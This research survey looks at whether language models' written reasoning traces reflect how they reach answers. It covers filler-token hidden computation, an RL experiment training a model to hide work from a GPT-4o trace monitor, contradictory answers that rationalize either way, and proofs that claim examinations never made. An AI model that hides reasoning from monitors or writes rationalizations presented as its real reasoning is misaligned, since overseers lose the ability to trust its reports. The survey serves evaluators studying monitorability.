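In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) propose checking whether each step in a trace depends only on the earlier steps that justify it, as a reader would assume. For each step, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could derive it, then measure how much the model's choice of that step also depended on the rest of the trace. They count this extra dependence as unfaithful. In their experiments, greater unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but had no consistent relationship with correctness.

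Their measure would not detect a leaked answer key, because it covers only dependence among the written steps and takes the question as given. If the model copied answer B from the prompt, its answer would not depend on the trace, so the measure would count no extra dependence.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of a trace reveals which steps mattered. They resampled from every step 50 times and recorded the share of runs that ended at the model's original answer. If $V$ is this share just before a step and $Q$ is the share just after it, the importance of the step is:

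$$A = Q - V$$

The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Most of the traces came from small Qwen3 models answering mathematics questions with their long reasoning mode switched off. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

In one trace, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first time, it wrote that it might have misread the problem, and its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. Later it wrote that it might have misplaced point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, because it had got a sign wrong there. The two steps have nearly the same wording, so a reader would have little reason to think one mattered much more than the other.

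Du and colleagues had language models of up to 32 billion parameters rate the importance of each step by reading the text. The larger models did better than chance, but even the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements would allow. The researchers then trained models to predict the measured importance. The table shows how many of the steps that these trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were actually consequential, on held-out questions from the benchmarks used in training.

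| Traces ending in | Consequential among top-ranked steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect answer | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| A correct answer | 8–16% | 72% |

The good result for incorrect answers may partly reflect how easy the consequential step was to spot, since in those traces it was often the one that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues also suggest that an obvious mistake may be easier to recognize than the step that led to a solution.

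This is a problem for anyone who reads traces to check how a model got its score, since most of the traces they read will end in correct answers. In the tank problem, a reader may think the model found the solution at the line where it combines the pump and drain rates, when the outcome was already settled by then or depended on an earlier line that looks routine. However, the experiment did not include human readers, and a stronger judge than the ones tested might do better.

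A step can also be necessary but score zero on this measure. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. The model may need the value of one part to work out the whole, but it computes that value correctly in every run, so the step has an importance of zero. Measured importance shows where the outcome was still uncertain, so a trace can score zero at every step even if the steps are sound and the model used them.

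They applied the same measure to a hint experiment, this time with the long reasoning mode switched on. The model judged 100 anecdotes in which readers had agreed that the author was in the wrong. Adding a cue to the prompt that suggested the opposite raised the share of answers taking that view from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In many traces, even a step that mentioned the cue did not change the outcome, because the cue had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began.

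An evaluator with access to the model can measure a disputed step's effect instead of judging it, by running the item many times from before and after that step. Measuring every sentence of a 144-sentence trace would take about 14,400 runs at 100 runs per sentence, so the method suits a few suspicious items better than a whole benchmark.

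## Experiments that replace the reasoning with filler text

Cutting the tank derivation short removes both its words and the passes through the network that the model made while writing them. A model that writes 60 tokens before answering has run its network 60 more times than one that answers at once. Each pass leaves internal values that later passes can use, and some of that computation might have nothing to do with the words.

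An experimenter can separate the effect of the written reasoning from the effect of the extra forward passes by replacing the trace with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the problem. If the model answers correctly more often after the filler than with no trace, the extra passes probably helped it without any written reasoning. Such a model could also write a neat derivation while reaching its answer in some other way.

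### What extra tokens can and cannot add

Sachan (2023), in *LLMs Are (Mostly) Not Helped by Filler Tokens*, explains why filler such as dots should help less than words. Filler tokens add parallel computation, but the model's fixed number of layers still limits how many dependent steps it can take. Written steps avoid that limit because later passes build on their results.

Filler should therefore help most with work that splits into independent parts. Sachan's example is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In Euclid's algorithm, each division needs the remainder from the one before, but a model could instead test many candidate divisors in parallel. The filler has to come after the question because the computation at each token cannot use later tokens.

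The first tests mostly found no benefit from filler text. Lanham and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace with a string of "..." tokens, varying its length from zero to that of the longest of 100 traces for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any of their eight benchmarks, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such strings in training. As with paraphrasing, the result is most informative on AQuA.

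Sachan found no gain from filler text for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and the gain held up under a second prompt. But it showed no clear gain on greatest common divisors, the task that should benefit most if the argument about parallel work is right. A commenter on the post suggested that the odd text had merely disrupted habits GPT-4 acquired from training on human feedback.

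### Models trained to compute over dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, investigated whether transformers cannot use filler text or had not learned to. They trained a small model (34 million parameters, four layers) from scratch on two artificial tasks.

In the first task, 3SUM, the model sees a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens:

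$$\exists\, i, j, k \text{ distinct}: \quad x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

For the inputs 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes because of the last three: 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. One method is to add every pair and look for a third input that cancels the sum. The pairs can be checked independently, so each dot can handle one. One layer adds the pair, the next checks for a match, and the model's final prediction depends on whether any dot found one.

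With six inputs, the model learned the task with or without dots. With twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, although the runs without dots trained for five times as long. Pfau and colleagues then froze all of the trained model except its last attention layer, which they retrained to do the task using only some of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, so the model was doing useful computation at the dots.

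The second task, 2SUM-Transform, is to count the pairs that add up to zero. A transformer can count them in one pass, so the experimenters shifted every digit using one of ten sets of shifts and identified the set only in the last token. This kept the model from matching pairs while it was reading. In the best of five runs, it scored 78.7% when answering immediately, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

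The models learned to use dots only under special conditions. Half of their training examples contained written steps that split into independent parts, like the pair sums in 3SUM, and the other half contained filler. Models that trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on 3SUM with 14 inputs, no better than models without filler. When later written steps depended on the results of earlier ones, filler gave no real benefit. Most human explanations have this serial structure, so Pfau and colleagues thought current language models were unlikely to have learned the skill from ordinary text.

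"Let's Think Dot by Dot" also notes that even with a very large number of dots, a transformer can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. So the result that written steps let an idealized transformer simulate any computation does not extend to filler.

Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, got small models to use filler on grade-school mathematics, again with close supervision. They put blocks of meaningless special tokens after the question and first trained the model to predict the next written reasoning step from each block. They then dropped the steps and trained on the final answer. They report that this matches or exceeds the accuracy of other methods for unwritten reasoning. Developers have a reason to pursue this because a model can process fixed tokens all at once, faster than it can write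 a trace.

### Frontier models that gain without special training

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that recent models could use filler without such training. He had them answer mathematics problems without a reasoning trace, and their accuracy improved when he added filler tokens or repeated the problem. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites his further finding that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens.

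Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The models had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. The prompt included ten solved examples in the same format. The table gives accuracy for seven of the models.

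| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
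| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. But outsiders cannot write the start of its reply through its interface, so the experimenters could not control the filler. Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have inflated the gain.

In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to reply "N/A" during the multiplication task whenever the correct product was odd, so its reply depended on a product it had not written out. Filler text raised its success on those items from 33.5% to 44.5% without reducing its multiplication accuracy on the remaining items. The gains were not significant in two harder conditions of the same kind.

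Brauer and colleagues found that filler improved accuracy in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained to write long reasoning traces. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On short systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The equations form a chain of dependent steps, so filler can also help with serial work, as long as the chain is short enough to fit within the model's layers. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model that the researchers kept from reasoning in words, improved from 31% to 46%.

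They then tested whether the model was computing at the filler dots. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, for example 93 plus Mozart's age at death (35) and 93 plus the atomic number of tungsten (74). While the model answered the first question, they replaced its stored internal values at the dots with those from the second. With 100 dots, the model gave the second question's answer in 13% of pairs, so the values at the dots were specific to the question and affected the answer.

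### Gains that have other causes

Filler can also raise a score without hidden work on the question. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, on multiplication without solved examples, the gain from filler remained when they blocked the filler tokens from drawing on the question, so it did not come from computation about the two numbers. The type of filler also mattered. Some word lists reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy to nearly zero because the model stopped using the short answer format.

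Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put long runs of slashes before the question, so the models could not use them to work on it. Six open-weight models still improved slightly on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 72.3% to 74.6% on the MATH-500 problem set. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to a shift in the values inside the model's first layer, and got similar gains by shifting those values directly, without extra tokens. Brauer and colleagues saw no gain from filler placed before the question on their tasks, so this effect probably does not explain their results.

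Repeating the question differs from adding filler because the repeated text carries information. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models in early 2025 with reasoning switched off and gave each prompt twice. Repetition raised accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and never lowered it significantly. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help. The researchers attribute the gain to reading order, since each word in the second copy can draw on the whole question, including parts that came after it in the first.

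In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier (2024) found no effect from repeating only the question on three question-answering datasets, so the benefit of repetition depends on the task and on what is repeated. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition made little difference. They note that reasoning models often begin a trace by restating the question, so part of the trace's benefit may come from that restatement rather than from the argument that follows.

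### Accuracy without a trace as a baseline for each item

All these experiments need a comparison run in which the model answers without reasoning. An evaluator can apply the same comparison to a single benchmark item by asking it many times with reasoning switched off and recording the share of correct answers. If the model solves the tank problem in 19 of 20 such runs, she cannot show that it needed the derivation in its trace, however careful the derivation looks. If it solves the problem in 4 of 20 runs without a trace, about what guessing among four options would give, and in 19 of 20 with one, the trace probably helped.

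A high baseline does not prove that the model ignored its trace. People who can do a sum in their heads may still rely on the paper when they write it out, and a model might do the same. Like early answering, the baseline does not show whether the model recalled the answer, used a leaked key or calculated it. A model with a fixed preference for option B would get the tank problem right every time by luck, so the evaluator should shuffle the options between runs.

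*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that decides in a single pass, on items sorted by whether one pass is enough to solve them. Jev answered 97.5% of the one-pass items correctly but only 74% of those that needed reasoning. However, the sorting can go wrong, because one lucky answer without a reasoning trace can put an item in the wrong group. Half of Jev's 16 errors on the one-pass items came from a harder set, on items that a direct readout had happened to get right.

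The way an experimenter turns off the reasoning also affects the results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 scored 2% on mathematics when told to answer directly and 96% with reasoning, and concludes that the model cannot work without its steps. But the model also scored 3% at labeling text as positive or negative, where guessing would score about 50%. Stricter formatting instructions reduced both scores to 0%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the model's replies were not usable answers. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 92% of the time without a reasoning trace.

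*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compares two ways of getting an answer without reasoning, on 963 questions and six models. One keeps the normal reasoning prompt and forces an answer before the first step, while the other prompts for the answer alone. Their average accuracies were similar, but the two methods may still disagree on individual questions, so an evaluator investigating one suspicious item has reason to try both.

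### From filler gains to a benchmark answer

The evaluator can refine the baseline by running the item a third way, with filler dots in place of the trace. The table applies only if she has repeated each run often enough to rule out luck.

| No trace | Filler | Full trace | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model did not need the trace to solve the item. |
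| Wrong | Right | Right | The model could solve the item without written reasoning, given extra tokens. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The written words probably helped, though they might include a copied answer. |

The last row is the least certain, because a model may fail with dots and succeed with another filler. Even the middle row does not show how the model solved the item in the original benchmark run, where it wrote a real trace. The experiments with frontier models show that unwritten computation can produce correct answers, but not that it produced any particular benchmark answer. The tasks were short and artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains as small compared with those from written reasoning.

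A reasoning trace also differs from a row of dots because its tokens already serve a purpose. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to work on one problem while writing about another. They gave Qwen3-235B two GSM8K questions at a time and used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering the second correctly. They used GPT-4o to check the reasoning on the first question and lowered the reward if it contained anything relevant to the second.

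The trained model answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly, but it had not hidden any work in the first trace. Deleting that trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, and replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy. The experiment tested only one model under a few training schemes, so other models might still learn to hide work this way.

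## Contradictory and illogical answers to ordinary questions

Models might behave differently in ordinary benchmark runs than in the experiments above, because ordinary runs have no planted hints or inserted mistakes. In work from 2025, revised in 2026, researchers looked for unfaithful traces in answers that nobody had tampered with. In one study they asked models factual comparison questions with the two items in both orders and looked for contradictions. In the other they searched correct solutions to hard mathematics problems for guesses presented as proofs.

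### Asking a comparison both ways round

The questions "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" have opposite answers unless X and Y are equal. If a model usually answers Yes to both, something other than the two sizes influences its answers.

The researchers built 4,834 such pairs from 29 collections of facts, such as the lengths of books and the latitudes of US cities. They used only obscure subjects to make the questions hard. They required at least two web sources for each value and paired subjects whose values differed by 5% to 25% of the property's range, so that the answers would be clear. ChatGPT-4o then screened the questions for ambiguity. Each model answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

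A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean toward the same answer, by at least 5 points, across all questions of the same form, such as every "Is A south of B?" question about US cities. The correct answer is Yes for half of each group, so an unbiased model would say Yes about half the time. If a model says Yes nine times out of ten to both questions in a pair, its accuracy is 90% on one and 10% on the other. That pair counts as unfaithful if the model also says Yes at least 55% of the time across the group.

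The table shows the share of pairs that counted as unfaithful for ten of the sixteen models and settings.

| Model | Long reasoning | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 6.54% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 4.50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 1.84% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
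| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

The lowest rates represent very few cases, with 18 pairs at 0.37% and two at 0.04%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself much less often with long reasoning than without it, but allowing more reasoning tokens did not lower the rate further. QwQ-32B had a higher rate than several models that don't write long traces.

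The leaning depends on the form of the question, so it isn't a general preference for Yes. In the 2025 analysis, the researchers shuffled the Yes rates among the groups 10,000 times, and for every model the real groups differed more than the groups in any shuffle. The effect was modest, with the variation between groups only 1% to 7.5% as large as the variation within them.

### Facts that change with the question

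The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning, whether the Hindi film *Taal* came out later than the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered Yes in all 25 runs, and it answered Yes to the reversed question in 23 of 25. The traces consistently gave the correct date for *Taal*, 1999, but the date for *Puratchikkaaran* varied, from 1990 in one trace for the first question to 2013 in one for the reversed question. Each trace compares its two dates correctly, so a reader would notice the problem only by reading both.

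The model evidently didn't know when *Puratchikkaaran* came out. When the researchers asked for the date directly, it gave ten guesses between 1987 and 2014, eight of them later than 1999. If it had guessed the same way during the comparison, it would usually have answered No to the first question, but it never answered No. The model acknowledged uncertainty about the dates in about a third of the traces, but not in any of the final answers.

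*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithfulness is more likely on questions like this one, where the model's prior belief is weak. Answers that stay the same with and without a trace come mostly from questions where that belief is strong. Early answering would therefore tend to flag different questions from those that produce contradictions.

A model sometimes contradicts itself by changing its criterion rather than its facts. When asked whether Carson City, Nevada, is north of Cape May County, New Jersey, R1 wrongly answered No in six of ten runs, arguing that the county's northernmost point is further north than the city. When asked whether the county is north of the city, it compared the county's main latitude with the city's and correctly answered No every time.

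In another pattern, the reasoning is correct until the last line, where the model gives the opposite answer. A judge model found such flips in 94% of the contradictory pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without long reasoning, and in 69% of GPT-4o-mini's. These figures are probably too high, because human annotators recorded only about half of the flips the judge reported, although some of the extra ones turned out to be real. Flips are less of a problem for someone reading traces than dates that change from one trace to another, because a flip is visible in a single trace.

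### Chance, ambiguity and plain error

Random variation could produce some contradictions. A model that answered Yes or No at random would show a 50-point gap on about 4% of pairs, and the gap would match the group's leaning in about half of those. The resulting rate of about 2% is higher than that of most of the better models, which presumably guess at random on only some of the questions.

The researchers therefore asked the eight models with the lowest rates each question in their unfaithful pairs 100 times. On average, 77% of the pairs still met both conditions, including 13 of R1's 18 and both of Claude's. So most of the contradictions are stable, but roughly a quarter of those in these eight models were noise. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

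They also varied the two thresholds and report that the ranking of models never changed, but their figures show it changing among the models with low rates. With an accuracy gap of 40 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a higher rate than ChatGPT-4o when the required leaning is 3 points, and a lower one when it is 10. The difference in rate between GPT-4o-mini and the best models remains at every setting.

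Ambiguous questions are a more serious rival explanation for the contradictions. Two annotators independently checked 200 pairs and judged 2.0% and 1.5% of them ambiguous. The researchers point out that these figures are well below the contradiction rates for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But they are above the rates for R1 and for Claude with long reasoning, so ambiguity could account for all of those two models' contradictions.

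Claude usually answered Yes both when asked whether the Venezuelan city of Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad in Ukraine and when asked the reverse. Sources give Mérida's area as either 27 or 59 square kilometres, depending on the boundary. Claude tended to choose whichever boundary supported a Yes, so the ambiguity doesn't fully excuse its reasoning traces.

Two more controls had mixed results. When the researchers allowed "N/A" as an answer, the rate of unfaithful pairs fell slightly for GPT-4o-mini, to 12.8%, and almost to zero for ChatGPT-4o, but rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also built 2,650 pairs of questions about places that lay almost directly north-south or east-west of each other, which makes the direction easier to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's rate was still 9.1%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 1.0%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no unfaithful pairs.

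A model that wrongly believes X is bigger than Y answers both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" incorrectly, but its answers don't contradict each other. They contradict each other only when they depend on how the question is worded.

That dependence doesn't prove that the answer came first, because the wording might influence which date the model recalls, and that date might then determine the answer. This would be a case of the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues describe. The researchers call their evidence for rationalization preliminary. They could partly predict the leaning from one model's internal values before its trace began, but in the 2025 version a similar result mostly disappeared when they repeated the training with different random starting points.

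*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the rationalization reading some independent support. In its experiments, changing a model's internal values before the trace pushed the model to a wrong answer. Some of the traces included invented facts that supported the answer, and in others the answer did not follow from the facts. These patterns resemble the moved dates and the flips, so an answer settled in advance can produce both, though it is not known whether it did so in the film question.

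### Guesses presented as proofs

The mathematics study used problems from the Putnam, a very difficult university competition. The researchers selected 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess, so that a right answer is strong evidence of having solved the problem. They tested two models from each of three developers, one with long reasoning and one without.

The researchers looked only at responses with the correct answer. A language model split each response into steps and identified the critical steps, on which the stated argument depended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about a step, such as whether it made an obviously invalid deduction, whether the deduction made the answer easier to reach, and whether the model acknowledged the problem later. If all eight answers fitted the pattern, a researcher read the response and made the final decision.

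One problem asks for every positive integer $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. The answer is $n = 1$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without long reasoning, tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ above 1, but the response contains no such examination.

| Model | Long reasoning | Correct answers | With a confirmed shortcut | Share |
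|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | No | 41 | 10 | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 69 | 13 | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 114 | 5 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 81 | 3 | 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 172 | 2 | 1% |
| QwQ-32B Preview | Yes | 115 | 1 | 1% |

The researchers report rates of 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ, but these match their counts only with the two models' totals swapped. The table calculates each model's share from its own total. Either way, the models with long reasoning had lower rates.

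Memorization could explain some of the cases, since a model that has memorized an answer can give it without a valid proof. To test this, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten problems from the December 2024 exam, held after its training data ended. The automatic check flagged 17 shortcuts, and the researchers confirmed 14. This shows that models also produce shortcuts on new problems, but not how often. The reported total of 91 correct solutions must be wrong, because five attempts at each of ten problems give at most 50.

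Honest mistakes are harder to rule out, and the researchers say they have not proved that the models were taking shortcuts. They asked the models to check their own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases, and the researchers take this as a sign that the stronger models can recognize their own bad logic. But it also flagged such a step in 40 of its 56 other correct solutions, so the result is weak evidence of that. The researchers suspect that many of Qwen 72B's cases come from incompetence.

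Shortcuts recur on the same problems. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve each of its 13 problems twice more, and 17 of the 26 new responses included a shortcut. Five of those 17 reached the right answer. An evaluator who looks only at correct answers will therefore see a minority of the shortcuts, but these are the ones that raise the score.

These traces could be unfaithful or just illogical. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates post-hoc reasoning from spurious chains, which look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. The film traces may belong to the first category. The Putnam traces might belong to either, or to neither if the model really did generalize from one failed example. The trace would then accurately show a bad method, apart from its false claim of a careful examination, and the model would still earn a point for a problem it did not properly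 solve.

The researchers also looked for mistakes that a model corrects silently, the behaviour that Han and colleagues provoked with planted arguments. In five models without long reasoning, such corrections appeared in at most 0.12% of correct answers on grade-school problems and about 2% on harder mathematics and physics. The researchers concluded that the models had probably memorized these items, and the 2026 version lists this as a negative result. If they are right, a silently corrected mistake may be a sign that the model recalled the answer.

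### Why these rates can be so much lower than in hint experiments

When Chen and colleagues planted hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces omitted the hint 75% of the time, yet at most 0.25% of its question pairs here were unfaithful when it used long reasoning. The two figures have different denominators, since the mention rate covers only cases where a hint changed the answer, while the contradiction rate covers every pair, including those where the model knew the facts. If a hint changed 40 of 1,000 answers and 30 of those 40 traces omitted it, the mention rate would be 25%, but only 3% of all answers would have an unreported influence.

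The mention rate has no equivalent for the reversed questions, because nobody knows which answers were changed by the model's leaning toward Yes or No. Among the contradictory pairs, the share of traces that mention this leaning may be close to zero. None of the traces that the researchers print gives it as the reason for the answer.

The tests also detect different failures. Hint experiments detect omissions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to treating omissions as unfaithful, but this objection has less force against the film traces, which contain incompatible dates. The contradiction test, however, misses weaker influences. If a model answers Yes to each question 70% of the time, its accuracy on the two differs by only 40 points, too little for the pair to count.

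Contradictions are also hard to find on questions of judgement, where good arguments can support several answers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their automated system used a language model to propose features that might influence a decision, then flagged those that made a statistically significant difference but that the traces did not cite as a reason. It found known biases, such as gender and race, and new ones, such as writing formality and fluency in Spanish. The method resembles a hint experiment, except that the researchers don't need to know the hint in advance.

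An evaluator can reverse some benchmark items herself, for example by asking in separate conversations whether the tank takes more than 20 hours to fill and whether it takes less. If the model answers Yes to both, at least one of the derivations is wrong or did not determine the answer. She would learn much less from consistent answers, because a model that had memorized "24 hours" would also get both questions right.

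## Comparisons of the trace with the model's internal states

Most of the experiments above rely on the text a model writes, but a model that memorized the answer to the tank problem may write the same text as one that worked it out. Researchers who can run a model on their own machines can also examine the numbers it computes while it writes.

When a transformer processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict something about the model, such as the answer it will eventually give. Researchers train the probe on activations and final answers recorded from many questions, then test it on new ones. If a probe can predict from the activations at the first word of the trace that the model will answer B to the tank problem, the activations contained information about that answer before the model wrote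 the derivation.

### Answers that a probe can read early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with traces in two open-weight reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B and the May 2025 version of R1. It used 5,280 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA's hardest subset, whose questions usually need several steps of reasoning.

They used three methods to predict the model's final answer from many points in each trace. A probe predicted it from the activations of all the tokens up to that point. Forced answering was the same test as early answering. A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to favour. It was instructed not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no leaning. A prediction counted as accurate if it matched the model's final answer, whether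 or not that answer was correct.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already strongly confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They measure this as the gap between the monitor and the other two methods. Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of them are based, explains in its summary of the work, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word does not imply deception.

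On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three methods started low and improved gradually. To put a number on the difference, the researchers compared how fast the methods improved. If $p(t)$ is the accuracy of the probe after a fraction $t$ of the trace and $m(t)$ is the accuracy of the monitor, the performativity rate is the average over the trace of:

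$$\left|\frac{dp}{dt} - \frac{dm}{dt}\right|$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 75% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 35% to 95%. The monitor gains 60 points and the probe gains 20, so the rate is the difference, 0.40.

| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
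| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means that the two methods improved at about the same pace, as one would expect if the written steps were producing the answer. But the rate would also be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, and on GPQA the probe and forced answering did stay somewhat ahead. The difference between easy and hard questions is also much larger for R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA is about half its rate on MMLU.

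One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% as soon as R1 had read the question. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's prediction as the answer cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, it cut token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy. Much of R1's text on MMLU's recall questions therefore contributed little to its score, and evaluators should not treat that text as a record of how R1 found the answer.

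Boppana and colleagues also examined the points where a model reconsiders, often with the word "Wait". In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained about 20 such points per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the others. The researchers conclude that reconsidering reflects real uncertainty, and their abstract claims that it occurs "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The result is weaker than that, because R1 still reconsidered in the steadily confident traces, though less than half as often. The researchers also found no consistent link between when a model reconsiders and when the probe's prediction moves, so a single "Wait" is poor evidence that anything changed at that point.

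### Whether a readable answer is a settled one

Another of their MMLU examples shows that an answer a probe can read may not be final. The question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which would be right in Python 2, rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too.

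*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five small instruction-tuned models on two-option questions. The researchers averaged the activations just before the trace, separately for questions the model went on to answer Yes and No, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe.

Its score was how often it ranked a random Yes question above a random No question, where guessing would give 0.5. It scored at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour. On logical deduction, where writing a trace generally helped accuracy most, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

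Adding this difference to the activations while the model wrote its trace flipped the answer more often than adding a random change of the same size, so the readable information does influence the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for decisions about whether to use a tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision before the first token of reasoning, and changing the activations flipped it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. After a flip, the trace often justified the new decision.

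But the answer a model had before writing anything influenced its final answer without settling it. On the anachronism questions, where the probe was nearly perfect, replacing the trace with a misleading one changed the answer more than half the time in every model.

Two other papers give reasons not to treat an answer that a probe can decode as the model's decision. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer a model gave when asked directly changed substantially during the trace and usually became stably correct only near the end. A probe may therefore find an answer in the activations that the model would not yet give. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may detect what the model is about to write next rather than its final answer. If the tank trace is about to mention "(B)" while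 listing the options, for example, a probe might pick up that letter instead of a conclusion.

A lasting rise in the model's own probability for the answer is a stronger sign of commitment. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked this probability in three model families on four reasoning tasks. It typically jumped after one pivotal step and barely changed afterwards, although the models often kept hedging and re-checking.

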